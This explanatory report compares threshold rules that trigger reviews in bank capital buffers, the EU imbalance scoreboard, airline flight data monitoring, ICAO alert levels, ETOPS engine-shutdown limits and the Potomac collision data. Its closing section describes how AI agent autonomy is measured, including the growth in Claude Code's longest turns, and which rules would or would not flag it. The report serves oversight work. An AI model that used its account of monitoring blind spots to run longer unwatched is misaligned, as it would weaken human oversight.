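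By January 2025, 17 countries in the European Economic Area had adopted the approach, according to a joint announcement by the ECB and the ESRB (2025). Their main reasons were that regulators may identify risks too late, that building the buffer slowly costs banks less, and that a larger releasable buffer helps against many kinds of shock. The later version of *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, from Denmark's Systemic Risk Council, also recommends starting early because regulators may not detect the build-up of risk in time.

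Regulators also hope to change how banks behave in a crisis. Banks are reluctant to let their capital fall below a required level, even when the rules permit it, because investors may take it as a sign of weakness. If the regulator lowers the requirement for all banks, no single bank stands out.

Under the original design, a missed warning left banks with no extra capital. With a neutral rate, they hold some in every ordinary year, so they have it even if no one foresees a crisis. Banks lending to German borrowers would have had this extra capital in 2007, when the guide was zero. Before Ireland's 2008 crisis, however, the guide was at its maximum of 2.5%, and banks holding capital at a neutral rate of 1% would have had less than half that amount.

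Regulators no longer treat the absence of a warning as a reason to set the requirement at zero, but they have not given up on early warnings. Most countries with a neutral rate expect it to raise the requirement earlier in the cycle, but not to make it higher at the peak. Regulators still have to decide when to go from 1% to 2.5%, using the same uncertain indicators.

The shift shows in Döme and Sigmund's figures, where countries with a neutral policy had rates about one percentage point higher than the rest. Whether a country had such a policy, together with the guide, accounted for 44% of the variation in rates. The finding is partly true by definition, because a country that promises a positive rate in normal times will usually have one, but it does show that a standing policy mattered much more than the trigger.

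EU rules still base the guide on credit, and some countries told the ESRB that this makes them hesitate to adopt a neutral rate. Others fear that a neutral rate would overlap with a separate buffer for systemic risk. The joint report of January 2025 suggested giving the credit gap less prominence in the legislation. The Basel Committee's guidelines of January 2026 allow a neutral rate but do not require one.

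Early activation of the countercyclical capital buffer is increasingly common in the euro area and beyond, according to *Informing the positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer using stress test data* (Caccavaio, Cascini and colleagues, November 2025). The Greek news site To Manifesto reported that the Bank of Greece kept its neutral rate at 0.5% for the second quarter of 2026 while finding no excessive credit growth. The ECB's *Macroprudential measures* lists two increases announced in the third quarter of 2026, to 1.25% in Lithuania from August 2027 and to 2.25% in Croatia from October 2027.

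### A scoreboard that leads to a review

The EU has another set of economic thresholds whose stated purpose is to select countries for a closer look. It created the Macroeconomic Imbalance Procedure in 2011, after the financial crisis exposed problems that its budget rules ignored, such as housing booms and large debts to foreign lenders. Each year the European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes a scoreboard for every member country. The first edition, in 2012, had ten indicators, including the current account balance, private debt, the flow of new credit, house prices and unemployment.

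The Commission set most of the thresholds at the upper or lower quartile of each indicator's past values across EU countries, generally from the mid-1990s to 2007, so about a quarter of those values lay beyond the threshold. Government debt was an exception, because the EU treaties already contained a limit of 60% of GDP.

A quartile identifies unusual values, whether or not they tend to come before a crisis. The Basel Committee instead examined how the credit gap had moved in the years before 24 crises. Quartiles are easier to calculate and need no list of crises, but they produce many crossings. If ten indicators each had an independent one-in-four chance of crossing, a country would cross 2.5 of them on average and would avoid all ten only about 6% of the time. Real indicators move together, so countries with no crossings are more common than that, but a rule that sent every country with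 a crossing to review would still select most of the EU.

The regulation therefore forbids reading the scoreboard mechanically. The Commission considers how many thresholds a country has crossed, by how much and in what combination, along with other data, and then names the countries that need an *in-depth review*, which is then mandatory. The Commission uses judgement in deciding which countries to review, whereas a bank regulator examines the evidence every quarter and uses judgement in choosing the response.

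In 2012 the Commission selected 12 countries and found imbalances in all of them. That confirmation rate is far higher than in the drug regulators' screening, but the Commission both chose the countries and judged the results. The high rate could mean that it chose well or that it was unlikely to clear a country it had chosen.

A review can conclude that a country has no imbalances, imbalances or excessive imbalances. If they are excessive, the EU can open a corrective procedure, which requires a plan and can end in fines for euro-area countries. *Audit of the Macroeconomic Imbalance Procedure* (European Court of Auditors, 2018) found that the Commission had never recommended opening the corrective procedure, although for years it had classed several countries as having excessive imbalances. The audit also criticised the Commission's classifications as lacking transparency, and found that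 its recommendations were often not closely tied to the imbalances in its reviews.

In *Is the European Semester effective and useful?*, Efstathiou and Wolff (2018), of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, found that governments' implementation of the EU's yearly economic recommendations had worsened, particularly in countries with excessive imbalances. Low implementation does not prove that the reviews were wrong, because many of the recommendations concern pensions, labour law or taxes, which only a national parliament can change. A bank regulator, by contrast, can raise a capital buffer with one announcement.

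## How do airlines decide which flights to review?

Airlines run software over the recordings of ordinary flights to find exceedances, which are values outside preset limits. A small team then examines the flights the software flags. Airlines have better data for this than drug or bank regulators do, because aircraft record every flight, including the thousands on which nothing goes wrong. An airline can therefore calculate how often an event occurs per flight.

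European regulators call the practice *flight data monitoring*. The American name is *flight operational quality assurance*.

### From the recorder to the review

An airliner carries a crash-protected recorder, the "black box" that investigators open after an accident. To monitor flights, airlines often use a second device, the *quick access recorder*, which can store more data and makes it easier to retrieve. *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, says this device can record more than 2,000 kinds of measurement in some aircraft. It records most of them once a second.

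Mechanics collect the data during scheduled maintenance, every 3 to 20 days, unless the aircraft sends it wirelessly. An airline may therefore learn of a dangerous approach almost three weeks late. Cockpit warnings have to protect the flight itself, and monitoring is meant to protect later flights from the same problem.

On the ground, software compares the recording with the airline's limits, such as a descent rate of 1,000 feet per minute on approach. A monitoring team of pilots' representatives and airline staff checks whether each exceedance is genuine and how much it matters. The team may send an aircraft for inspection, ask the crew what happened, or recommend a change in training, procedures or equipment. Often it only adds the event to a database.

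The team then has to check that the remedy worked. In an example from *Flight Data Monitoring* (2013), published by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, a new procedure makes aircraft descend so fast that they nearly set off ground-proximity warnings. The airline changes the procedure and keeps watching the other measurements at that airport, in case the change has only replaced one danger with another.

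ICAO has required such monitoring since January 2005 for commercial aircraft over 27 tonnes, a class that includes every Boeing 737 and Airbus A320. British and European law contain the same requirement. *Flight Data Analysis Programmes (FDAP) for air transport operations* (2025), from Australia's regulator, CASA, describes monitoring as mandatory for operators of certain aircraft and optional for others. Monitoring is voluntary in the United States, where the guidance is more than twenty years old but the FAA still lists it as active.

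### Where the limits come from

European airlines share advice on setting limits through the voluntary European Operators Flight Data Monitoring forum (EOFDM). EOFDM's *Flight Data Monitoring Analysis Techniques and Principles* (2021) is industry good practice rather than official guidance. It starts with the aircraft's limits in the flight manual and the airline's operating procedures, which are usually stricter. Where neither gives a number, the airline can look at the spread of values across its own flights. The airline also considers which risks concern it most.

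An airline's limits mostly mark deviations from the way it intends its aircraft to fly. None of the sources for these limits is a list of past accidents comparable to the Basel Committee's list of crises, so an airline can set limits for a new aircraft type that has never crashed. But a limit alone doesn't show how dangerous a deviation is.

The limit an airline sets also determines whether it learns of a problem before or after an aircraft may have been damaged. Suppose the manufacturer requires an inspection after any landing harder than 2.1 g, or 2.1 times the force of gravity. A limit of 2.1 g would catch the landings that need an inspection, but by then the aircraft may already be damaged. A limit of 1.8 g would also catch landings that came close, so the airline could notice if they were becoming more common at one airport, but it would have many more events to review, most of them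 harmless.

Airlines can set one limit for tracking trends and a higher one for reviewing individual flights. In the FAA's example, software counts every bank angle above 45 degrees, and the airline follows the trend by airport, runway and phase of flight. At 60 degrees or more, its team may also investigate the flight and contact the crew.

These angles are illustrations, and a real airline may need lower ones. *Task-saturation* (Corry, 2026) reports that an Aer Lingus A320 with 146 people on board banked to 44 degrees in an incident at Dublin, which a 45-degree limit would have missed. The airline has since banned orbits, in which an aircraft flies a full circle, during approaches. The right limit also depends on height, because a bank that is safe at 5,000 feet could put a wingtip into the runway at 20 feet. The sample list in the UK CAA's *GM2 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* has separate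 events for excessive bank below 20 feet, below 100 feet, from 100 to 500 feet and above 500 feet, but no angles, which each airline chooses for itself.

### How the software decides that a limit has been crossed

A limit also needs *trigger logic*, the exact conditions under which the software records an event. One common condition is a *confirmation time*, which makes the software ignore readings that cross the limit only briefly. With a confirmation time of five seconds, a single false reading of 60 knots from a taxiing aircraft has no effect, but a pilot who taxis too fast for six seconds triggers an event.

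Badly written logic can flag nearly every flight. The A320's training manual recommends taxiing at less than 10 knots in turns of more than 90 degrees. Most aircraft turn by more than that in total between the runway and the gate, so EOFDM advises measuring the change of direction within a set time to identify the sharp turns.

Data4Safety, a European programme that pools flight data from many airlines, wrote a more elaborate rule for *unstable approaches*, in which the aircraft is too high, too fast, out of line with the runway or not properly set up for landing. Its *Guidance for Identifying Unstable Approach with Flight Data* (2022) gives 12 criteria, which the programme tested on about 1.4 million flights. The table shows four of the criteria.

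| Condition below 1,000 feet | First limit | Second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Descent rate | Over 1,200 feet per minute for 5 seconds | Over 1,500 feet per minute for 3 seconds |
| Speed above the reference landing speed | Over 20 knots for 3 seconds | Over 35 knots for 3 seconds |
| Bank angle | Over 15 degrees for 3 seconds | Over 30 degrees for 3 seconds |
| Engine thrust | Below the fleet's 1st percentile for 10 seconds | None |

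Between 1,000 and 500 feet, an approach counts as unstable only if it meets three different criteria, but below 500 feet one is enough. If an aircraft descends at 1,300 feet per minute for six seconds from a height of 800 feet and everything else is in order, its approach does not count as unstable. The same descent from 400 feet would make the approach unstable.

Data4Safety found that tighter limits worked less well. A descent rate limit of 1,000 feet per minute for three seconds, close to the FAA's example, produced many false alarms. An airliner on the usual three-degree path at 140 knots descends at about 740 feet per minute, so a small correction can briefly take it past 1,000. The thrust limit is set at the 1st percentile because no single value suited all engines. Like the quartiles in the EU's economic scoreboard, a percentile limit identifies unusual values, whether or not they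 are dangerous.

EOFDM suggests sorting events into *severity levels*, each with its own response. Its examples use the cockpit system that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground.

| Level | What the limit marks | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Departure from normal procedure | Slightly fast descent for a moment | Watch the trend |
| 1 | A main protection approached or exceeded | "Sink rate" alert | Plan to reduce the trend |
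| 2 | Safety margin reduced to the last barrier | "Pull up" alert | Find the root cause of each event |
| 3 | The dangerous state itself | "Pull up" alert and a near collision with the ground | Full investigation |

Severity measures how far a value exceeded its limit, which is different from the risk on that flight. Landing much too fast may be a severe exceedance but carry little immediate risk on a runway twice as long as the aircraft needs. A near collision with a vehicle on the ground may leave no clear trace in the flight data. The forum therefore wants an analyst to judge the risk from weather, traffic and crew reports as well as the flight data.

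### Why a crossed limit is not yet an event

An instrument landing system sends out a radio beam, the *localizer*, along the centreline of a runway. If an aircraft moves far from the beam on approach, the software records an exceedance. But the crew may be performing a sidestep, in which they line up with one runway and then move across to land on a parallel one. In that case the sensor data is accurate, but nothing is wrong. The FAA uses this example to explain *event validation*, the step in which a person decides whether an exceedance was a real departure from normal operation. Event validation corresponds to the step in drug safety in which a reviewer reads the reports behind a statistical flag.

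Other exceedances come from bad data. Data4Safety found that the recorded beam deviation could be random on runways that have no landing system. In one of EOFDM's examples, software measured how quickly helicopters tilted at take-off while their ground speed was below 15 knots. One aircraft did not record ground speed, so many of its flights showed no tilt. The analysts fixed the problem by switching to airspeed and widening the range.

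Airlines can find many such faults before they rely on a rule. EOFDM recommends first running the rule on flights with known problems, to see how many it misses, and then on a week or a month of ordinary flights, to see how many false alarms the team would have to check. But the known problems mostly come from crew reports, so the first test does little to show whether the rule would catch problems that crews never noticed or chose not to report.

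Even after testing, the first live data usually lead to changes. The FAA warns that tuning takes longer than airlines expect, and that three to six months usually pass between the first recordings and the official start of a programme. *Exploiting Runway Excursion Precursors* (Darby, 2013) describes a British trial on 837 flights by one airline's A320s, in which the researchers changed some of their criteria for a stable approach after seeing early data. They found, for example, that approaches with vertical guidance from the ground differed so much from those without it that each type needed its own, comparable measures.

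Tuning can also hide a problem, because an airline can always get rid of false alarms by raising the limit. EOFDM asks airlines to document the reason for each limit and the date of every change. Those records let an analyst tell whether events became rarer because pilots flew better or because someone changed the limit.

### What preset limits miss

An exceedance count leaves out everything that happens within the limit. Airlines can instead take the same measurement on every flight, such as the highest speed on final approach, and study the whole distribution.

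A limit finds the few flights that were far from normal, but small shifts shared by many flights show up much sooner in the distribution of all flights. Suppose an airline flies 500 approaches a month at an average of 5 knots above the reference speed, with a standard deviation of 5 knots, and sets its limit at 20 knots above the reference speed. If the speeds follow a bell curve, about 0.7 flights a month will cross the limit. If crews start flying 1 knot faster on average, the expected number rises to 1.3 a month, and it would take a long time to distinguish that increase from chance. But the monthly average normally varies by only about 0.2 knots, so a 1-knot rise in the average stands out almost immediately.

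The FAA considers combined data from many flights more useful than data from a single flight for finding the causes of systemic problems. If every aircraft type descends too fast at one airport, the approach procedure there may be at fault, but if only one type does, the airline should look at how its pilots fly that type. The next section covers the rules for when a trend requires a review.

Both methods depend on someone choosing what to measure. EOFDM warns that a programme with only narrow, specialised rules may miss problems that nobody foresaw, and it recommends starting with broad ones, such as a rule that flags any landing that uses too much runway. *Anomaly detection* goes further by looking for flights whose recordings are unlike the rest. For example, software can group flights with similar recordings and pick out those that fit no group. In principle, this can reveal an odd combination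 of values on a flight that stayed inside every preset limit.

An unusual flight can still be safe, so experts have to review the flights on the list. Each review may take longer because there is no broken limit to start from. The method will also miss a bad habit that all of an airline's crews slowly adopt, because their flights will form a group and look normal.

However well an airline sets its limits for the approach, they cannot flag flights that go wrong only during the landing itself. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, cite a study of 16 years of runway excursions, in which aircraft run off the side or end of the runway. Just over half of the excursions on landing followed a fully stable approach and were due to problems that arose only during the landing. Recommendations from the British trial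 included extra limits for the landing, such as touching down more than 2,500 feet beyond the start of the runway.

### The gatekeeper

An airline could also use these recordings to discipline its pilots. To prevent that, American programmes hide identifying details as soon as the software processes the data. Only a *gatekeeper*, usually a captain from the pilots' association, can link a flight to its crew, and only for a limited time. The gatekeeper must agree before anyone contacts a pilot.

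Suppose the software finds a bank of 62 degrees at 3,000 feet. The analysts can see what the aircraft did but not who was flying. If they can't explain the bank, they ask the gatekeeper, who looks up the crew and calls the captain. The captain may say that turbulence from a larger aircraft ahead rolled the plane. The gatekeeper can pass that explanation on to the analysts without naming the captain.

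The FAA may not use data from a programme it has approved to take enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except over criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline gives the FAA combined data without names and reports what corrective action it is taking. An airline can run a programme without approval, but then it does not get this protection.

Pilots accept constant monitoring because the airline and the regulator agree not to use it to punish them. Many American airlines have to negotiate the terms with a union before monitoring starts, and the FAA calls this agreement crucial to winning pilots' support. Where the law requires monitoring, airlines could record flights without pilots' consent. But the data show only what the aircraft did, and a crew that fears punishment has good reason not to explain why the aircraft did it.

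Australian rules allow exceptions to this protection. An airline can disclose a pilot's identity to the people who analyse the data, a pilot appointed to liaise with crews, anyone the pilot agrees to in writing, and anyone entitled to it by the regulator or the law. A manager who sees the same serious mistake on five flights may still not know whether one pilot made it five times, so dealing with a pilot who repeats a mistake depends on the gatekeeper noticing and acting.

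### What happens after an unstable approach

Unstable approaches provide some of the best evidence on whether crossing a limit changes what people do. Airlines tell crews to abandon an approach that doesn't meet the stability criteria, climb away and try again, which is called a *go-around*. They also use the same criteria as a threshold for reviewing flights afterwards.

Crews mostly do not follow the rule. Blajev and Curtis, drawing on several earlier sources, report that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews continue 95% to 97% of these to landing. Per 100,000 approaches, that is 3,500 to 4,000 unstable ones but only 105 to 200 resulting go-arounds. A separate count by Figuet and Waltert (2023) supports this. They used radio broadcasts from aircraft to track 6.7 million landings at 20 large European airports and found 20,196 go-arounds for any reason, or about 300 per 100,000.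 If crews had abandoned every unstable approach, there should have been at least ten times as many.

Unstable approaches end in accidents more often than stable ones, but almost all of these landings are safe, so the rule can seem too strict to a pilot judging from experience. *Examining Unstable Approaches* (2022), from the airlines' trade association IATA, lists an unstable approach as a factor in 26% of approach and landing accidents from 2016 to 2020. If 4% of approaches are unstable, they are about eight times as likely as stable ones to end in an accident. The UK CAA's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026), based on British data from 2024 and 2025, reports that an adverse event is 80 to 100 times more likely when a crew continues an unstable approach.

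The two estimates cover different kinds of events, and organisations define an unstable approach differently. The British estimate consists largely of hard landings, late touchdowns and tail strikes, many of them too minor to count as accidents. Both estimates show that exceeding the limit is dangerous, but they don't prove that a go-around would have been safer each time. Pilots told Blajev and Curtis's project that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits.

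The project surveyed 2,340 pilots to find out why they continue unstable approaches. Pilots did not consider the criteria realistic, and they underestimated the risk of landing from an unstable approach. *Why pilots sometimes persist when it's safer to stop* (The Aeronautical Journal, 2026) adds a psychological explanation called *cognitive lockup*, which is the tendency to stay with the current task when a more urgent one appears.

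Managers, who could see the pattern in their airlines' data, were generally disengaged from the problem. Only 128 gave usable survey answers, so this finding is less certain than the one about pilots. Blajev and Curtis recommended that airlines set targets for go-arounds and follow up every landing from an unstable approach without punishing anyone. They also wanted criteria that pilots would find more relevant. They thought automatic cockpit alerts might help most. An alert reaches the crew while they can still go around, whereas the monitoring team may not see the flight for days.

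Monitoring detects changes in the rate of unstable approaches. When air traffic collapsed in April 2020, pooled flight data showed a sharp rise in that rate, and IATA told airlines to check their own figures. The rate soon returned to an acceptable level but began rising again that November. In August 2026, the UK CAA warned that more crews were landing from unstable approaches, although British airlines had been required to monitor their flights for two decades. It told the airlines to find out why, using crew feedback, safety reports and training records alongside the flight data.

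## When does a trend in aviation safety data force a review?

A rise in an aviation safety rate forces a review only if a rule specifies how large the rise must be and who must respond. American regulations set such a threshold for engine shutdowns on twin-engine flights far from an airport. For most other events, airlines set their own alert levels, usually from the previous year's figures. Near Washington's Reagan National Airport, airliners and helicopters came close to each other about 13 times a day, but the regulator had no standard way of counting these encounters, and nobody was required to investigate why there were so many until two aircraft collided in January 2025.

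### Alert levels based on last year

ICAO's method compares this year's rates with last year's. The airline calculates the average and *standard deviation* of last year's monthly rates. The standard deviation measures how far the rates typically are from the average. The airline then draws lines on its chart at one, two and three standard deviations above the average. ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* gives an example with four yearly rates of 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the lines are at 3.5, 4 and 4.5.

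Until 2018, ICAO's safety management manual treated any of these patterns as an alert:

- One month is above the three-deviation line.
- Two months in a row are above the two-deviation line.
- Three months in a row are above the one-deviation line.

The fourth edition of ICAO's *Safety Management Manual (SMM)* (2018) keeps the standard deviations but no longer lists the three patterns. It adds that the higher lines often correspond to more senior managers and more urgent action. ICAO still presented this edition on its website in November 2026. A newer *Safety Intelligence Manual* has taken over and expanded that edition's guidance on data, to support a revised safety standard. The revised standard applies from 26 November 2026, according to ICAO's *Safety Management*.

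Suppose an airline averaged 4 incidents per 10,000 flights last year, with a standard deviation of 1. The lines one, two and three standard deviations above the average are then at 5, 6 and 7. The table shows this year's rates.

| Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 4.4 | 7.3 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 6.1 |

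March's rate of 7.3 triggers an alert immediately because it is above the top line. The rise that begins in June never reaches that line, but the rates for September, October and November are all above 5, which triggers an alert in November. By then the rate has been rising for six months.

A simpler rule that flagged any month above 5.5 would also have caught the climb in November. But if monthly rates follow a bell curve and vary independently, that rule would give at least one false alarm in more than half of normal years, compared with about 5% for the three patterns together. An airline that applies the three patterns to 20 unrelated indicators should still expect about one false alarm a year.

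The patterns can also miss a real change. A rate that alternated between 5.9 and 4.9 all year would trigger no alert, even though its average would be 35% above normal.

Rare events are harder to monitor this way. Suppose a small airline had ten incidents last year, with none in four months, one in each of six months and two in each of the other two. The top line would be at 2.9 incidents a month, so three in one month would set off an alert. Even if the airline is as safe as before, chance alone would produce such a month in almost half of all years.

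ICAO warns that triggers work best with plenty of data. They suit purely technical systems, such as aircraft engines, better than systems in which people interact with technology, because measurements of human activity are less reliable. Managers are also not obliged to change anything when the data cross a trigger.

### How a new baseline can hide a rise

At the end of the year, the airline in the example calculates new lines from this year's rates. The average is now 4.9 and the standard deviation is still about 1, so the lines move up to roughly 6, 7 and 8. If the rate then settles at 5.9, it triggers no alert, even though incidents are almost 50% more common than two years earlier.

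The spike in March makes the new lines even looser. If the March rate had been an ordinary 4, next year's top line would have been at 7 instead of 8. ICAO's manual notes that more volatile data lead to a more generous trigger. An airline that has had an erratic year therefore gets more room the next year.

Updating the baseline can hide a large change that builds up over several years. Suppose the yearly average rises by 0.6 a year, from 4 to 7, while the standard deviation stays at 1. Random variation would set off an alert in perhaps one year in three, but reviewers who compared the rate with the previous year's would find only a small increase. On the original chart, the average would now be at the top line. The monthly check on the water meter failed in the same way, as did the credit gap in very long booms.

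An airline can avoid this by also comparing each year with a fixed starting point. In one of ICAO's examples, an organisation starts from 100 runway excursions per million aircraft movements in 2018 and aims to halve that rate by 2022. It meets its 2019 target of fewer than 78 but misses its 2020 target of fewer than 64. Because all the targets are based on the 2018 rate, a bad year cannot make the next target easier.

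However, targets can distort the data. ICAO warns that setting a maximum number of safety reports may discourage people from reporting, while setting a minimum may lead them to report trivial matters. A fixed baseline becomes less useful as the airline changes its aircraft and routes. But it is better for spotting slow changes, while a baseline from the previous year's data is better for spotting sudden ones, so an airline has reason to keep both.

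### Engine shutdowns: a number that compels a review

For many years, American rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within an hour's flight of a suitable airport because of concerns about engine reliability (FAA, 2003). Newer aircraft were more reliable, and from 1985 the FAA let some of them fly further from an airport under a programme called ETOPS, or extended operations (FAA, 2003). *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (FAA, 2007) put the programme into regulations.

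One of these regulations, section 121.374 of the Code of Federal Regulations (*Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS*), requires an airline to conduct a review if its engines shut down in flight more often than a set limit. The limit is different for each range of diversion times, which determine how far from an airport the airline may fly.

| Longest permitted diversion | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours |
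|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 |
| Over 120 and up to 180 minutes (207 in the North Pacific) | 0.03 |
| Longer | 0.02 |

The airline calculates the rate over the past 12 months, using all engines of that type in its ETOPS fleet. If the rate exceeds the limit, the airline must carry out a "comprehensive review of its operations" to look for common causes and systemic errors. Within 30 days it must send the FAA a report of its investigation and any necessary corrective action.

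Suppose an airline with approval for 180 minutes has 20 twin-engine aircraft, each of which flies 4,000 hours a year. That makes 160,000 engine hours, so the limit of 0.03 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours allows 4.8 shutdowns a year. The fifth shutdown within 12 months therefore forces a review, even if managers believe it was bad luck.

The airline must report each unplanned shutdown to the FAA within 96 hours, investigate its cause and take corrective action that the agency accepts, even if its shutdown rate is below the limit. If the rate exceeds the limit, the airline must also look for what the shutdowns have in common.

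The limits largely reflect the risk that, after one engine stops, the other will fail before the aircraft lands. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the chance that the second engine fails independently during a two-hour diversion is 1 in 10,000. At 0.03 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the chance during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 11,000, so the stricter limit roughly offsets the longer diversion.

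The FAA also tied approval for longer diversions to engines' service records. Under the FAA's *Appendix K*, an aircraft type normally needs at least 250,000 engine hours across the world fleet and, for 120-minute approval, a shutdown rate of 0.05 or less. The manufacturer must then act to keep the world rate at or below 0.05 for 120 minutes and 0.02 for 180, according to regulations reproduced by ARSA (2024), a trade association of repair stations. Once airlines have made all the modifications that approval requires, the 120-minute limit also falls to 0.02.

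The North Pacific exception has a separate history. The FAA's current guidance, *AC 120-42B*, replaced a 1988 circular and several policy letters, including one from March 2000 on flights of up to 207 minutes (180 plus 15%).

The arithmetic behind the limits assumes that the two engines fail independently, but contaminated fuel or a mistake by the same mechanic could stop both, so the review has to look for common causes. The regulation also restricts work on the same critical system of both engines during one maintenance visit. If an airline cannot avoid such work, a different technician must work on each engine or a second qualified person must supervise. Either way, someone must test the result.

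The limits stay the same when an airline's record gets worse, so even a slow rise can exceed them. The Code of Federal Regulations of 2008 already contained the same figures for the two shorter ranges. But fixed limits become looser as engines improve. Defense Daily reported, after regulators had approved some 207-minute flights, that the fleet's rate had been about 0.01 in recent years. The rate of an airline with 180-minute approval could triple from 0.01 to 0.03 without the airline having to conduct the wider review.

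These thresholds also suit large airlines better than small ones. An airline with three such aircraft has 24,000 engine hours a year, so a single shutdown gives a rate of 0.042 per 1,000 engine hours and forces a review. With ordinary engines that fail at a rate of 0.01, this would happen by chance in about one year in five. For the airline with 20 aircraft, chance would produce five shutdowns in only about one year in forty. The small airline's false alarms add fairly little work, however, because it must investigate the shutdown anyway.

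### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, then asked what data on close encounters already existed.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) lists 15,214 encounters between October 2021 and December 2024 in which an airliner and a helicopter were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. In 85 of these, about two a month, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. KBIA (2025) reports 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings in the same period, or 62 for each of the 15,214 encounters.

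The figures came from Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), an FAA programme that pools radar data, airlines' flight data and reports from pilots and controllers. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, called it a source "that FAA could have used any time", FlightGlobal reported. Other organisations also held some of the relevant data.

| Record | Who had access | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport |
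|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports | Airlines and ASIAS | 85 in 2020–2024, about 18 a year |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | FAA air traffic managers and ASIAS | 26 in 2011–2023, about 2 a year |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | FAA air traffic managers and ASIAS | 90 in 2013–2024, about 8 a year |
| Confidential reports to NASA | The public | 33 in 1988–2024, about 1 a year |
| Army near-miss reports | The army | None in 2019–2025 |
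| Aircraft positions | ASIAS | 15,214 in 2021–2024, about 4,700 a year |

Written reports showed only a few events a year, too few for a reliable alert level. The position data showed hundreds of times as many, but the FAA did not routinely combine such data for analysis. Confidentiality also made it harder to assemble the evidence, because airlines and pilots contribute to ASIAS on condition that it protects their data, and even the NTSB needs the approval of the programme's board for its requests. The FAA had also stopped updating its public near-collision database in 2021 because of a software change.

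The FAA did have a threshold for single encounters. One of its systems scores each encounter by how close the aircraft are, how close they are likely to get and how fast they are approaching each other. It sends those that pass a set level of risk to a team for review. This resembles an airline's limits for single flights. But the FAA had no comparable threshold for how often close encounters happened at one airport, because it had no standard way of defining and tracking them.

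An alert level like ICAO's might not have helped. The 15,214 encounters average about 390 a month, and if the monthly number was fairly steady, an ordinary month would have been well below the alert lines. Alert levels based on past data can detect a worsening rate, but not one that has always been dangerous. A fixed limit, like the one for engine shutdowns, could have forced a review even if the rate never changed.

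Choosing that limit would have been difficult. Controllers often let helicopter pilots keep clear of airliners by sight, so a close encounter was not necessarily a violation, and the position data do not show when controllers had allowed this. The count also covers only one airport, which investigators chose because of a crash. If many other airports had similar rates, a limit low enough to flag this one would have flagged them too.

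But people had noticed the danger without a threshold. In April 2024 a pilot reported a collision alert on approach, caused by a helicopter the pilot never saw about 300 feet below, and asked for better separation. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* notes that the FAA had also failed to act on recommendations from local air traffic staff. The NTSB's probable cause includes both that failure and the failure to regularly review helicopter routes and the available data. A threshold could have forced the FAA to review them, but it could not have guaranteed that the agency would then move the route.

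After the accident, the FAA restricted helicopter traffic, removed the route, reduced the number of arrivals and added controllers, according to FLYING's *NTSB Cites Multiple Factors Behind Washington Midair Collision*. These measures make a similar collision at this airport less likely, but they do not set a limit on close encounters that would force a review at other airports.

The NTSB also made 33 recommendations to the FAA, and in September 2026 it judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB*). One dispute is over whether aircraft must carry equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. Congress had not settled the matter by July, when the House and Senate still had competing bills (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*).

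Aircraft have continued to come too close to each other. *A passenger jet that came too close to Trump's Marine One helicopter* (Skores, 2026) describes one such case in August. In November, a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warned of continuing risks at Reagan National Airport (DCA) and called for stronger safety oversight and a full assessment of the airport's capacity (Ryan, 2026, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*). According to AIN's *Task Group* (2026), the committee behind the report also found an unresolved conflict over the altitudes required on routes there.

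## How is AI autonomy monitored now, and what would the older rules flag?

AI companies monitor autonomy mainly by recording how long their agents work without stopping, how often users approve actions in advance and how large the tasks are. Several of these figures have risen sharply since late 2025, but none of the main safety frameworks or laws specifies how large a rise requires a review. Aviation's alert levels would have flagged the growth in Claude Code's longest runs within weeks, if the baseline predated the rise. A rule like the bank regulators' credit gap might never have flagged it.

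### The longest runs of Claude Code

Anthropic's February 2026 autonomy study uses data from two sources. One is the interface through which other companies build products on Claude. This data covers thousands of customers, but the researchers could not reliably link individual actions into sessions. The other is Claude Code, where they could follow whole sessions, but only in one product that people use mostly for programming.

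For Claude Code, the researchers measured the length of each *turn*, which runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same.

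In the earlier example of an airline whose crews all began to fly slightly faster, the change showed up in the monthly average long before it showed up in the count of extreme flights. The pattern was the opposite in Claude Code, where the growth was in the longest 1% or so of turns, so someone who watched only the median would have missed it.

The rise was smooth, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. The researchers conclude that better models were not the only cause, and suggest that experienced users were also gaining trust, trying more ambitious tasks and benefiting from improvements to the product. If so, tests on each new model would have missed the part of the change that happened between releases.

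After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and newcomers may use the tool more cautiously. People returning from holiday may also have switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. The researchers offer both explanations as guesses because they could see only the combined effect in their data.

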